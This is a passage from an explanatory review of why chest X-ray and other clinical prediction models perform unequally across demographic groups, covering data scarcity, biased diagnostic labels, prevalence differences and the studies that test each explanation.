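The constant σ measures how much the model's error for a group depends on that group's own data, and τ measures how much it depends on the shared pool. If the shared term dominates, men's X-rays improve the model's accuracy for women nearly as much as women's X-rays do, which would explain why Larrazabal's balanced sets did so well. The formula also implies that extra examples bring diminishing returns. When data are equally informative in every group, the mix with the lowest average error therefore includes minorities at more than their share of the population.

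### Deciding whose data to collect

Gathering medical images is expensive, so it helps to know in advance whether adding more patients to the training data would narrow a performance gap, and which patients to add. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, built a tool for this called AEquity and applied it to chest X-rays.

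1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. The team used 512 Black and 512 white patients, about 3% of the available data.
2. For each finding, train an autoencoder on growing numbers of images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Record the rebuilding error at each sample size.
3. Fit a curve to those errors and calculate from its bend a single number, the AEq. A higher AEq means that the images are harder to learn and that the model needs more or better examples.
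4. Calculate the AEq for Black patients, for white patients and for both together.
5. If the combined sample is no harder to learn than the separate ones, collect equal numbers from both groups. If it is harder, one group is probably more varied than the other, so collect extra data from the group with the higher AEq.

A large difference between the two groups' own AEq values can also mean that the label stands for different things in each group. More patients would not fix that, and the team recommends choosing another label. But the AEq measures how hard images are to rebuild, not how often a diagnosis is wrong, so it is only an indirect guide to whether a group's error is as low as it can get.

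The team then followed this advice to assemble training sets of up to 30,000 X-rays. Compared with ordinary data collection, this reduced the difference in AUC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings.

| Finding | AUC, white patients | AUC, Black patients | Gap reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 91% |
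| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29% |

The percentages don't reliably show who benefited. The 96.5% reduction was in a gap that was already tiny. The real successes were atelectasis and oedema, where Black patients gained a lot and white patients lost nothing. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients, and for consolidation it got worse for everyone.

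These AUCs are also low for chest X-ray models. Little changed when Gulamali and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate network. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix of training data. The widest gap was for collapsed lung, where the AUCs went from 0.82 and 0.74 to 0.81 and 0.74. Black patients' AUC for pneumonia did rise, from 0.77 to 0.78.

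The team also used AEquity on a national health survey to predict deaths, and reports a gap up to 80% smaller. However, that comparison changed both the mix of participants and the label (death within five years instead of one) at once. The printed AEq values (6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for white participants) are also puzzling, because by the tool's own rule the team should have added data from white participants, but it added data from Black participants.

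All of these tests selected records from existing databases instead of collecting data from new patients, which is harder. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting particular groups can expose them to more surveillance or bypass their consent, and Gulamali and colleagues mention the long history of mistrust between those groups and medical researchers.

### Synthetic patients

If real patients from a group are hard to find, a developer can generate artificial images. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text descriptions, to produce chest CT slices for a given age, sex and COVID-19 status. They generated 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis, and used them to train a COVID-19 classifier. They scored the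 classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

| Training data | Average over ten age-sex groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

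The order of training mattered a great deal. When the synthetic slices were mixed with 500 real ones, they outnumbered them 80 to 1, and the classifier learned quirks of the generator. Training on the synthetic slices first and the real ones afterwards meant that the real slices could correct this. Demographic balance mattered too. Training on synthetic slices that copied the uneven demographics of the real data gave worse results than training on the real data alone.

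The 0.52 is impressive, but it took more than 585 real slices to produce, because the generator had learned from 62,829. Those same 62,829 slices also appear to have served as the test set, which could inflate the result. It is also unclear how well the generator follows instructions about age. A separate program guessed the age band of the synthetic slices correctly only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The work covers one disease, one dataset and one generator.

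In similar work on chest X-rays, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares a new generator with an earlier one, RoentGen-v2. Classifiers trained with the new generator's images typically had a higher AUC in all ten sex, race and age groups, in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. That makes it a better generator, but the comparison doesn't show whether synthetic patients help as much as the same number of additional real ones.

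### Gaps that a shortage does not explain

This explanation fits women least well. The models underdiagnose them even though women account for 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, far above the 25% at which Larrazabal's team saw harm. That 48% is about 178,000 images, more than the whole NIH collection.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested the explanation more broadly in *CheXclusion*. For each group, they checked whether the model detected a disease better when the group made up a larger share of its cases. Only 6 of 33 correlations were statistically significant, and five of those involved age groups. In the NIH data, women made up 45% of the cases of each of three conditions: consolidation, nodules and collapsed lung. The model's sensitivity was 16 points lower for women than for men on consolidation and 8 points lower on nodules, but 5 points higher on collapsed lung.

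The explanation could still be right. Most of the 33 correlations were positive, as we would expect if it were. Each was based on at most 14 diseases, and the team set a very strict threshold for significance because it ran so many tests. A correlation in MIMIC-CXR had to reach about 0.76 to be significant, so a real but moderate link would have been missed. But a positive correlation doesn't prove that a shortage of patients is the cause, because a group that supplies many of a disease's cases often has a higher prevalence of it, and that alone can raise sensitivity at a shared cut-off.

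In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation more directly. They took models already trained on a task and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a model that detected fluid around the lungs was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up all of the additional data or none of it. On skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate for pictures from one source if the additional data included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's poor performance on that group reliably predicted whether more of its data would help.

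A better predictor was how far apart the two groups were in the model's internal features. If the features of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis overlap, examples from one group also teach the model about the other, but if they are far apart, each group needs its own examples. This may partly reconcile the results with Larrazabal's. Another important difference is that Alloula's models had already been trained on both groups before the experiment began, whereas Larrazabal's all-male models had never been trained on a woman's X-ray.

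The cause of a gap can also differ between two traits in the same images. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the sex and age mix of the training data for a skin cancer model. They concluded that the sex gaps came mainly from imbalance in that data. The age gaps did not, because the model did best on younger patients whatever the mix, which suggests that the lowest error a model can reach is higher for older skin.

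Training on equal numbers of women and men doesn't guarantee equal performance either. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) found that a network detected the disease better in women, although Raumanns's team notes that the training data were balanced by sex.

A model can predict better for a smaller group than for a larger one. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, predicted childhood obesity from the health records of 9,554 children in the Philadelphia area. Black children made up 25% of the sample and white children 60%, but the AUC was 0.79 for Black children and about 0.75 for white children. Asthma was one of the strongest predictors, and half of the children with that diagnosis were Black. The team suspects that the records contained more useful information about Black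 children, which in Chen's terms means less noise and a lower floor on error.

Having too few patients from a group in the training data should make a model's scores for that group less reliable, so the model should be worse at ranking ill patients above healthy ones in that group. But the racial gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found within hospitals were in false alarms at the shared cut-off, not in ranking. More data would not necessarily remove those gaps.

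Defenders of this explanation can still argue that a head count is the wrong measure. If one group's images are more varied, that group needs more than an equal share of the training data, a situation AEquity tries to detect. A group can also be large overall but have few patients in some subgroups. MIMIC-CXR includes many women, but few under 20 and even fewer with any one rare disease. The evidence about women is also weak evidence about Native American patients, who supply about one in 350 of the images with a recorded race. For groups that small, a shortage is still a likely cause of at least part of any gap, and few hospitals could fix it with their own patients.

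## Second explanation: the recorded diagnoses reflect unequal care

A model learns to predict the diagnoses a hospital recorded, and hospitals miss a lot of illness. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the disease looks rarer in that group's records than it is, and even a model that fits the records perfectly will underestimate the group's risk. Adding more patients would not help, because their records would have the same fault. For the same reason, testing the model on other records from the same hospital may not reveal the problem.

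Unequal care can get into the labels in three ways. A developer may choose a target that depends on how much care people receive, such as cost. Doctors may test one group less, and developers often count untested patients as healthy. The radiologist or software that turns a scan into a label may also make more mistakes for one group.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should get a place. These algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and target of one of the most widely used algorithms, details that companies normally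 keep secret. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to estimate what their care would cost the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

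Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients received less care for the same amount of illness. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The team points to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and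 to distrust and discrimination.

The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. But the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. When the team trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only the target, the effect was smaller but still large.

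| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the model identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

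Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer changed the model's target to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is unusually good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the excess.

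Relabelling requires a better label, though. The count of chronic conditions comes from recorded diagnoses, so it leaves out any illness that no doctor has found. Health systems that choose patients this way also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, which isn't certain.

AEquity, the tool for deciding whose data to collect, can also compare possible labels before anyone trains a full model. Gulamali and colleagues tried it on 1,024 patients' insurance records. With total cost as the label, the high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on the tool's scale, which means one group would need roughly 40% more examples than the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. The team already knew from the 2019 study which label was better, so the comparison mainly tested the tool.

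### Untested patients counted as healthy

Many hospital models predict conditions whose diagnosis depends on a laboratory result, such as sepsis. Developers usually label patients who never had the test as negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examined what happens when testing rates differ between groups, which they call disparate censorship.

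Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 who are ill. Doctors test 80 of the ill patients in one group and 50 in the other, so the records show that 8% and 5% are ill. A model that can distinguish the groups will learn those figures, even without race as an input, because other inputs can act as proxies. A model that cannot distinguish them will give both groups the same risk of 6.5%, which is below the true 10%.

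Chang, Sjoding and Wiens worked out the general conditions under which unequal testing makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other.

| How the groups differ | When a gap in ranking appears |
|---|---|
| Not at all, in their inputs or in what those inputs imply about illness | Never, however unequal the testing |
| One group has more risk factors | When doctors undertest the higher-risk group |
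| The same symptoms imply different risks, as with heart attacks in women and men | When doctors' testing decisions don't follow each group's true order of risk |

A surprising consequence of the second row is that, in simulations, the AUC gap stayed at or below 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly every case in the lower-risk group, because that group had few cases to miss. The simulations assumed that tests are always right and that the inputs fully determine who is ill. The results also cover only ranking, not calibration.

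Differences in testing are real but seem fairly small once patients reach an emergency department. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and at the University of Michigan's hospital. It paired visits by Black and white patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and urgency score from the triage nurse. In Boston, pairing reduced the gap in how often Black and white patients got blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

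| Test | White patients tested, Boston | Black patients tested, Boston | Black patients compared with white, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 2.0 points lower |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.9 points lower |
| Blood culture (infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.7 points lower |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | 2.2 points higher |

In Boston, Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than similar white patients. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, the records would understate serious infections in Black patients by about 8%. This error could matter, but it is much smaller than the distortion in the cost algorithm. For heart damage, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

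The matched figures could still understate the problem. Triage nurses may underrate Black patients' illness, although the results were similar without the urgency score. Hospitals admitted fewer of the matched Black patients, so they would have had fewer chances to be tested later. The study also leaves out people who never reached a hospital.

Missing tests also affect X-ray models differently. A patient who never has a chest X-ray is absent from MIMIC-CXR rather than labeled healthy. Undertesting therefore cannot directly explain the chest X-ray gaps, though it can change which patients appear in the data.

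### Estimating the diagnoses that doctors missed

Medical records can show signs of unequal testing. If doctors usually find a slow disease late in one group, many people in that group probably had it for years without a diagnosis. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use this pattern to correct the labels for diseases that only get worse. They use a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unobserved states from the data recorded over time.

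1. **True disease state.** In each six-month period, a patient has no disease, early disease or late disease. The records don't show this directly. Patients can get worse but never better.
2. **Chance of a test.** This depends on the true state and on characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and diabetes. In late disease, the method gives everyone the same chance, on the grounds that symptoms will prompt a test.
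3. **Recorded result.** The records show a negative test, a diagnosis of early or late disease, or no test. "No test" no longer means healthy.
4. **Fitting.** A program finds the rates of falling ill, getting worse and having a test that make the actual records most probable.
5. **Filling in.** For each undiagnosed patient outside the best-monitored group, the program estimates the probability that doctors would have diagnosed them if they had tested them as often as that group. It then assigns diagnoses at random according to those probabilities and leaves existing diagnoses alone.
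6. **Training.** The developer trains an ordinary prediction model on the completed records.

The final model therefore predicts who would receive a diagnosis under better testing, which is still not quite the same as who is ill.

In simulations with 50,000 patients, a fifth of them in an undertested group, a model trained the standard way underestimated that group's risk. The group had 34% more cases than the model predicted. The correction reduced this excess to 1%, while removing group membership from the inputs only reduced it to 30%.

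The team then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people from UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. Doctors diagnosed 3,524 of them within five years, nearly four in five at a late stage. People with no disease or early disease had, on average, a 2.5% chance of getting the relevant urine test in any six months, compared with 58% for people with late disease. Diabetes raised the odds of a test tenfold. Women's odds were 31% lower than men's. But non-white patients' odds were 49% higher than white patients', and people in the most deprived areas also had slightly higher odds. The team suggests that illnesses missing from its data may explain the last two results.

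Among people without diabetes, there were 55% more cases than the ordinary model predicted, but only 1% more than the corrected model predicted. These cases included diagnoses that the correction method had filled in, so the result mostly shows that the method is internally consistent. An independent check would require testing a sample of patients, whether or not their doctors had ordered a test. The AUC was 0.73 for both models.

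The example is also weak evidence about under-served groups. The ordinary model underestimated risk almost equally for men and women. The best-monitored group was white men outside the most deprived areas who had diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The fitted rates imply that a 57-year-old in that group had about a one-in-three chance of being tested in any six-month period. Doctors have good medical reasons to test such patients often, so much of the difference in testing is not unfair.

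The method assumes that tests are never wrong, that testing rates stay constant over time, and that early disease progresses equally fast in everyone. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated a test that missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the undertested group still had 20% more cases than the corrected model predicted. When they simulated faster disease progression in that group, it had 10% fewer cases than predicted. It is hard to tell from the records alone whether a late diagnosis resulted from infrequent testing or from fast-progressing disease.

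For under-served patients, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone with late disease is equally likely to be tested. Some people struggle to get care even when they are seriously ill. The simulations did not cover this case.

### Mistakes in reading the scan

Chest X-ray labels can be wrong because the radiologist misread the image or because software misread the radiologist's report. If the software missed 10% of reported pneumonias in every group, it would lower every group's recorded rate by the same proportion, but if it missed 5% in one group and 15% in another, it would create a difference between the groups that was not in the reports.

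Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned in 2021 that developers had checked this software's overall accuracy but not its accuracy in different groups. They also noted that the NIH collection, where they found more underdiagnosis in men, used different labelling software from the other two. The software may explain that result, but the NIH hospital also had very different patients.

Researchers can look for software errors by having people read a sample of reports from each group, but to find what the radiologists missed, they need some other measure of the patient's condition.

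Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict patients' own reports of knee pain from knee X-rays, instead of radiologists' grades of joint damage. The model's scores explained more of the difference in pain between Black and white patients than the grades did. This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the grades left out, and that a model trained on the grades would have learned to leave them out too. Reported pain is also an imperfect label, since people differ in how they experience and describe it, but it doesn't depend on what a radiologist noticed.

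### Whether models amplify the bias

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues make the stronger claim that models amplify the bias in their labels. They argue that doctors already underdiagnose under-served patients, so the labels understate illness in those groups, and that the models then miss more of the illness the labels do record.

An example shows why this is plausible but hard to prove. Suppose each of two groups has 100 ill patients.

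| | Better-served group | Under-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom doctors diagnosed | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Diagnosed patients whom the model flags | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| Undiagnosed ill patients whom the model flags | 10 | 24 | |
| All ill patients whom the model flags | 82 | 69 | 13 |

The model narrows the gap from 20 patients to 13 when the count includes the 34 ill patients it flags whom the doctors missed. The second row leaves these patients out, so the gap in that row widens to 27. In the hospital's records, those 34 correct results look like false alarms. A study that uses the recorded diagnoses as the truth therefore cannot show whether the model has amplified the doctors' bias or reduced it.

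To settle the matter, researchers would need diagnoses that did not depend on the original label, such as one from a CT scan, for a sample that included patients whom doctors had called healthy. They would then have to show that the gap in missed illness was wider for the model than for the doctors. The 2021 study had no such diagnoses. Yang's team came closer by finding that radiologists had smaller gaps than CheXzero, but other radiologists supplied the reference answers.

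Amplification could also build up over time. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe a feedback loop in which a model underestimates a group's risk, doctors who rely on it test that group less, and the next model learns from records with even fewer diagnoses. They present this as a danger and have not observed it. Confirming it would require showing that testing of the group fell after a hospital adopted a model, and fell further than at similar hospitals without one.

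Biased labels alone also cannot explain the gaps measured in chest X-ray studies. A model that reproduced its labels perfectly would have no measured errors in any group, however biased the labels. Real models make errors, and at a shared cut-off they tend to miss more illness in groups where the disease is recorded less often, whether it is truly rarer there or doctors have diagnosed it less often.

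## Third explanation: the groups differ in how common a disease is and how it looks

Younger patients who have a chest X-ray are healthy more often than older ones. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 15% of those under 40. The figures are 9% and 14% for Asian women, and 9% and 21% for Black women. Missed diagnoses may explain some of this difference, but heart and lung disease does become more common with age. When groups differ in this way, a model can make different errors in each, even if every label is correct and every group is large.

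Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, used these figures to criticise the 2021 underdiagnosis study. They argue that the groups in its data may differ in their make-up, such as their age (population shift), in how common each disease is (prevalence shift), and in how often doctors mislabel their X-rays (annotation shift). Under population and prevalence shift, the same signs on an X-ray still indicate the same disease in every group, so a developer can correct the model by reweighting the data or adjusting the cut-off. Under annotation shift, doctors label the same shadow as disease in one group and "no finding" in another, and the most effective remedy, perhaps the only one, is to label the images again. A higher underdiagnosis rate could come from any of these shifts, so a developer can't tell from the rate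 alone what to fix.

### One cut-off, two error rates

Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to a single number, x, which is higher when the chest looks healthier. x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ill patients and on 2 for healthy ones. The curves are the same for older and younger patients, and every label is correct. The only difference is that 10% of older patients are healthy, compared with 20% of younger ones.

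The model combines x with what it learned in training about how common illness is. If p is the share of a group that is healthy, then

odds of being healthy = p/(1 − p) × e^(2x − 2)

The first factor is the odds that the patient is healthy before anyone looks at the image. The second is how much more common that value of x is among healthy patients than among ill ones. The model classifies a patient as healthy when the probability of being healthy exceeds 50%, which means the odds exceed 1.

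| | Older patients (10% healthy) | Younger patients (20% healthy) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of x needed for "healthy" | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Underdiagnosis rate (ill patients called healthy) | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Overdiagnosis rate (healthy patients called ill) | 54% | 38% |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 26% | 23% |

The younger patients have two and a half times the underdiagnosis rate of the older patients and less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered this inverse pattern consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. It appears in this example even though the labels are correct and the model makes as few mistakes in each group as any model could with this information, with an AUC of 0.92 in both. A different probability cut-off would change the numbers but not the pattern. The last row also matches the 2021 results, in which an all-clear was wrong less often for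 younger patients than for older ones.

The example works only if the model can tell older patients from younger ones. If it couldn't, it would have to use the same cutoff for x for everyone. With groups of equal size, it would then miss 3.1% of ill patients and overdiagnose 45% of healthy patients in both groups. But its probabilities would be wrong for both groups. Among patients it gave a 50% chance of being healthy, 39% of the older ones and 59% of the younger ones would actually be healthy.

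Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ only in prevalence, a model that cannot use group membership has the same sensitivity and specificity in each group. The best model that uses group membership is calibrated in each group, but its error rates generally differ between them. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real differences in health.

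An experiment with artificial brain scans shows the same thing. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023), Stanley, Souza and colleagues made 2,002 scans by deforming an image of an average brain. One small deformation represented a disease. Another, elsewhere in the brain, marked membership of an invented group. In that group, 70% had the disease, compared with 30% of the rest. When the marker was next to the diseased region, the neural network's sensitivity in the marked group was 22 percentage points higher, and its false-positive rate 20 points higher, than for the same brains without the marker. When the marker was on the other side of the brain, the differences were 17 and 12 points. Without a visible marker, the gaps were minimal, although the groups still differed just as much in prevalence.

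Real chest X-rays contain many such markers. Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to predict a patient's group from the image in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.93 for distinguishing over-60s from younger patients, about 0.94 to 0.95 for white from non-white patients, and 0.98 to 0.99 for men from women. This shows that a disease model could use the information, though it doesn't prove that one does.

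Even a model that did not recognise a patient's group could miss more illness in one group if its patients tended to have diseases that are harder to see. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that 27% of white patients' scans in its MIMIC-CXR sample showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. Excluding scans labelled "no finding", the figures work out at about 39% and 26%. The patients whom the 2021 models missed were less likely than other ill patients to have this fluid, so it seems to be one of the easier findings to see. The models would then miss ill Black patients more often simply because fewer of them had it.

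### Matching the groups before comparing them

Glocker's team tested how much of the gap such differences explain. They randomly resampled the scans in the test set, with replacement, to balance the racial groups in size and match them in age and disease prevalence, then measured the errors again. This removed part of the gaps in both collections. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients, so age probably explained some of the apparent racial gap.

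The part of the gap that remained is hard to interpret. Giving every group the same prevalence in the test set doesn't undo what the model learned in training. In the worked example, the underdiagnosis rates would stay at 1.8% and 4.5%, because each is a share of the ill patients only. Matching can remove the effect of a different mix of ages or diseases, but any remaining gap could still come from different prevalences in the training data.

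*meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen, uses a test set of 1,757 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The set includes about 35 cases of each of 11 labels for each of the five largest racial groups, so the mix of diseases is fairly even across groups. The specificity of the "no finding" label still differed significantly between racial groups, and so did the underdiagnosis rate, which is one minus that specificity. The AUC did not differ significantly, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a test set this small. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) uses similar rebalancing before comparing AUCs by race, sex, age and the direction of the X-ray.

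If the groups' error rates differ because one group's scores are lower overall, the group with fewer false alarms should also have more missed disease. Lotfinia and colleagues checked this in their 117 chest X-ray models. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed disease in 60 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40 without the finding, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% from white patients. Among those with the finding, they caught it in 50% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% from white patients.

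The evidence from CheXpert was weaker. The same group ranked lowest on both measures in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance. Black patients usually had the fewest false alarms and the most missed disease.

Age does not explain all of the racial difference in false alarms. When the team compared patients within the same hospital, age band and X-ray direction, the difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. It also appeared in all 13 models in which the image network had random settings and only a simple final classifier had learned from data, so the gap doesn't depend on how developers train large networks. The gap probably comes from the X-rays and labels themselves, but the test can't distinguish a disease that is truly rarer in one group from one that doctors record less often.

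### When the test labels contain the same errors

Bernhardt and colleagues' second argument is about how researchers test for bias. The 2021 study randomly split each collection into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels.

Suppose an under-served group has 100 ill and 400 healthy patients, but doctors recorded 20 of the ill patients as healthy, so the records list 80 ill and 420 healthy. One model misclassifies 10% of the truly ill patients and 10% of the truly healthy ones, the same rates as in a better-served group whose labels are all correct. Another model repeats the doctors' mistake and classifies all 20 overlooked patients as healthy.

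| | Accurate model | Model that copies the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 80 patients recorded as ill | 72 | 72 |
| Flagged, of 20 ill patients recorded as healthy | 18 | 0 |
| Flagged, of 400 healthy patients | 40 | 40 |
| Underdiagnosis rate according to the records | 10% | 10% |
| True underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 28% |
| Overdiagnosis rate according to the records | 58 of 420 = 13.8% | 40 of 420 = 9.5% |
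| True overdiagnosis rate | 10% | 10% |

The accurate model seems to overdiagnose the under-served group because the records count its 18 correct detections among the overlooked patients as false alarms, while the model that misses 28% of the ill looks fair. These figures assume that the 20 overlooked patients look as ill on their X-rays as the other 80. If doctors overlooked them because the signs were faint, an accurate model would probably miss more than 10% of them.

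Bernhardt and colleagues point out that blaming the model for a gap in underdiagnosis leads to a contradiction. It requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training labels come from the same random split, so they would be largely correct too, and the model would have had no biased labels to learn from. The labels are noisy. In CheXpert's own evaluation, the software's labels for "no finding" had an F1 score of only 0.76 when compared with radiologists' labels. This noise matters most in the smallest groups, such as patients who belong to two under-served groups at once.

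As the example shows, faulty test labels make an accurate model appear to *over*diagnose the under-served group. The 2021 study found less overdiagnosis in those groups, so faulty labels alone would not produce its result if the model were fair. If doctors really had overlooked more illness in those groups, the test may have made the problem look smaller than it was.

Faulty labels can also exaggerate a gap. In *segmentation*, a model outlines an organ or tumour, and researchers score it by comparing its outlines with reference ones. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports a "biased ruler" effect, in which one measure of the gap between age groups rose by about a third, from 0.080 to 0.106, when the reference outlines were of lower quality.

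### The reply, and what it gets right

In a companion critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference in performance to a group. A confounding factor is linked to both the group and the errors. Age is the obvious one here, because Black patients in these collections are younger and younger patients are healthier.

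Seyyed-Kalantari's team published a joint reply to both critiques. According to Lee's news article *Diagnosis* (*The Pathologist*, 2022), they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

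Bernhardt and colleagues accept that if a model's error leads to a patient being wrongly sent home, the consequences could be equally bad whatever caused the error. They don't claim that the 2021 models were fair.

In the worked example, reducing the younger patients' underdiagnosis rate from 4.5% to 1.8% would mean calling them healthy only when the model gives at least a 69% probability that they are, instead of 50%. Among 1,000 younger patients, this would catch about 22 more ill people and raise about 32 more false alarms. Many doctors would accept that exchange. But accepting it means judging a missed illness to be worse than a false alarm, and then 50% is the wrong cut-off for older patients too. Raising it to 69% for everyone would lower underdiagnosis in both groups, to 0.6% among older patients and 1.8% among younger ones, but the younger patients' rate would still be about three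 times as high.

So the two sides disagree more about what causes the gap than about whether it matters. If prevalence is the cause, a hospital can reduce the harm by choosing a more cautious cut-off. But if the labels are the cause, the model may have learned to give very low scores to the patients doctors overlook, and changing the cut-off will not reliably find them.

### Diseases that look different

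A disease can also be equally common in two groups but harder to see in one of them. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), a review, covers this problem in a section titled "Is it biased or is it just more difficult?" Its main example is chest X-rays of women, where breast shadows can hide or imitate disease near the base of the lungs. Radiologists have this problem too. Similarly, breast cancer is harder to find in women with dense breast tissue.

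A difference in visibility, unlike one in prevalence, should lower the AUC in the affected group, because the image contains less information. This drop should also appear at every hospital. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this on the NIH and CheXpert collections. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so they used one per patient. They trained models on training sets with no women, half women or only women, and repeated each experiment with ten different splits of the data.

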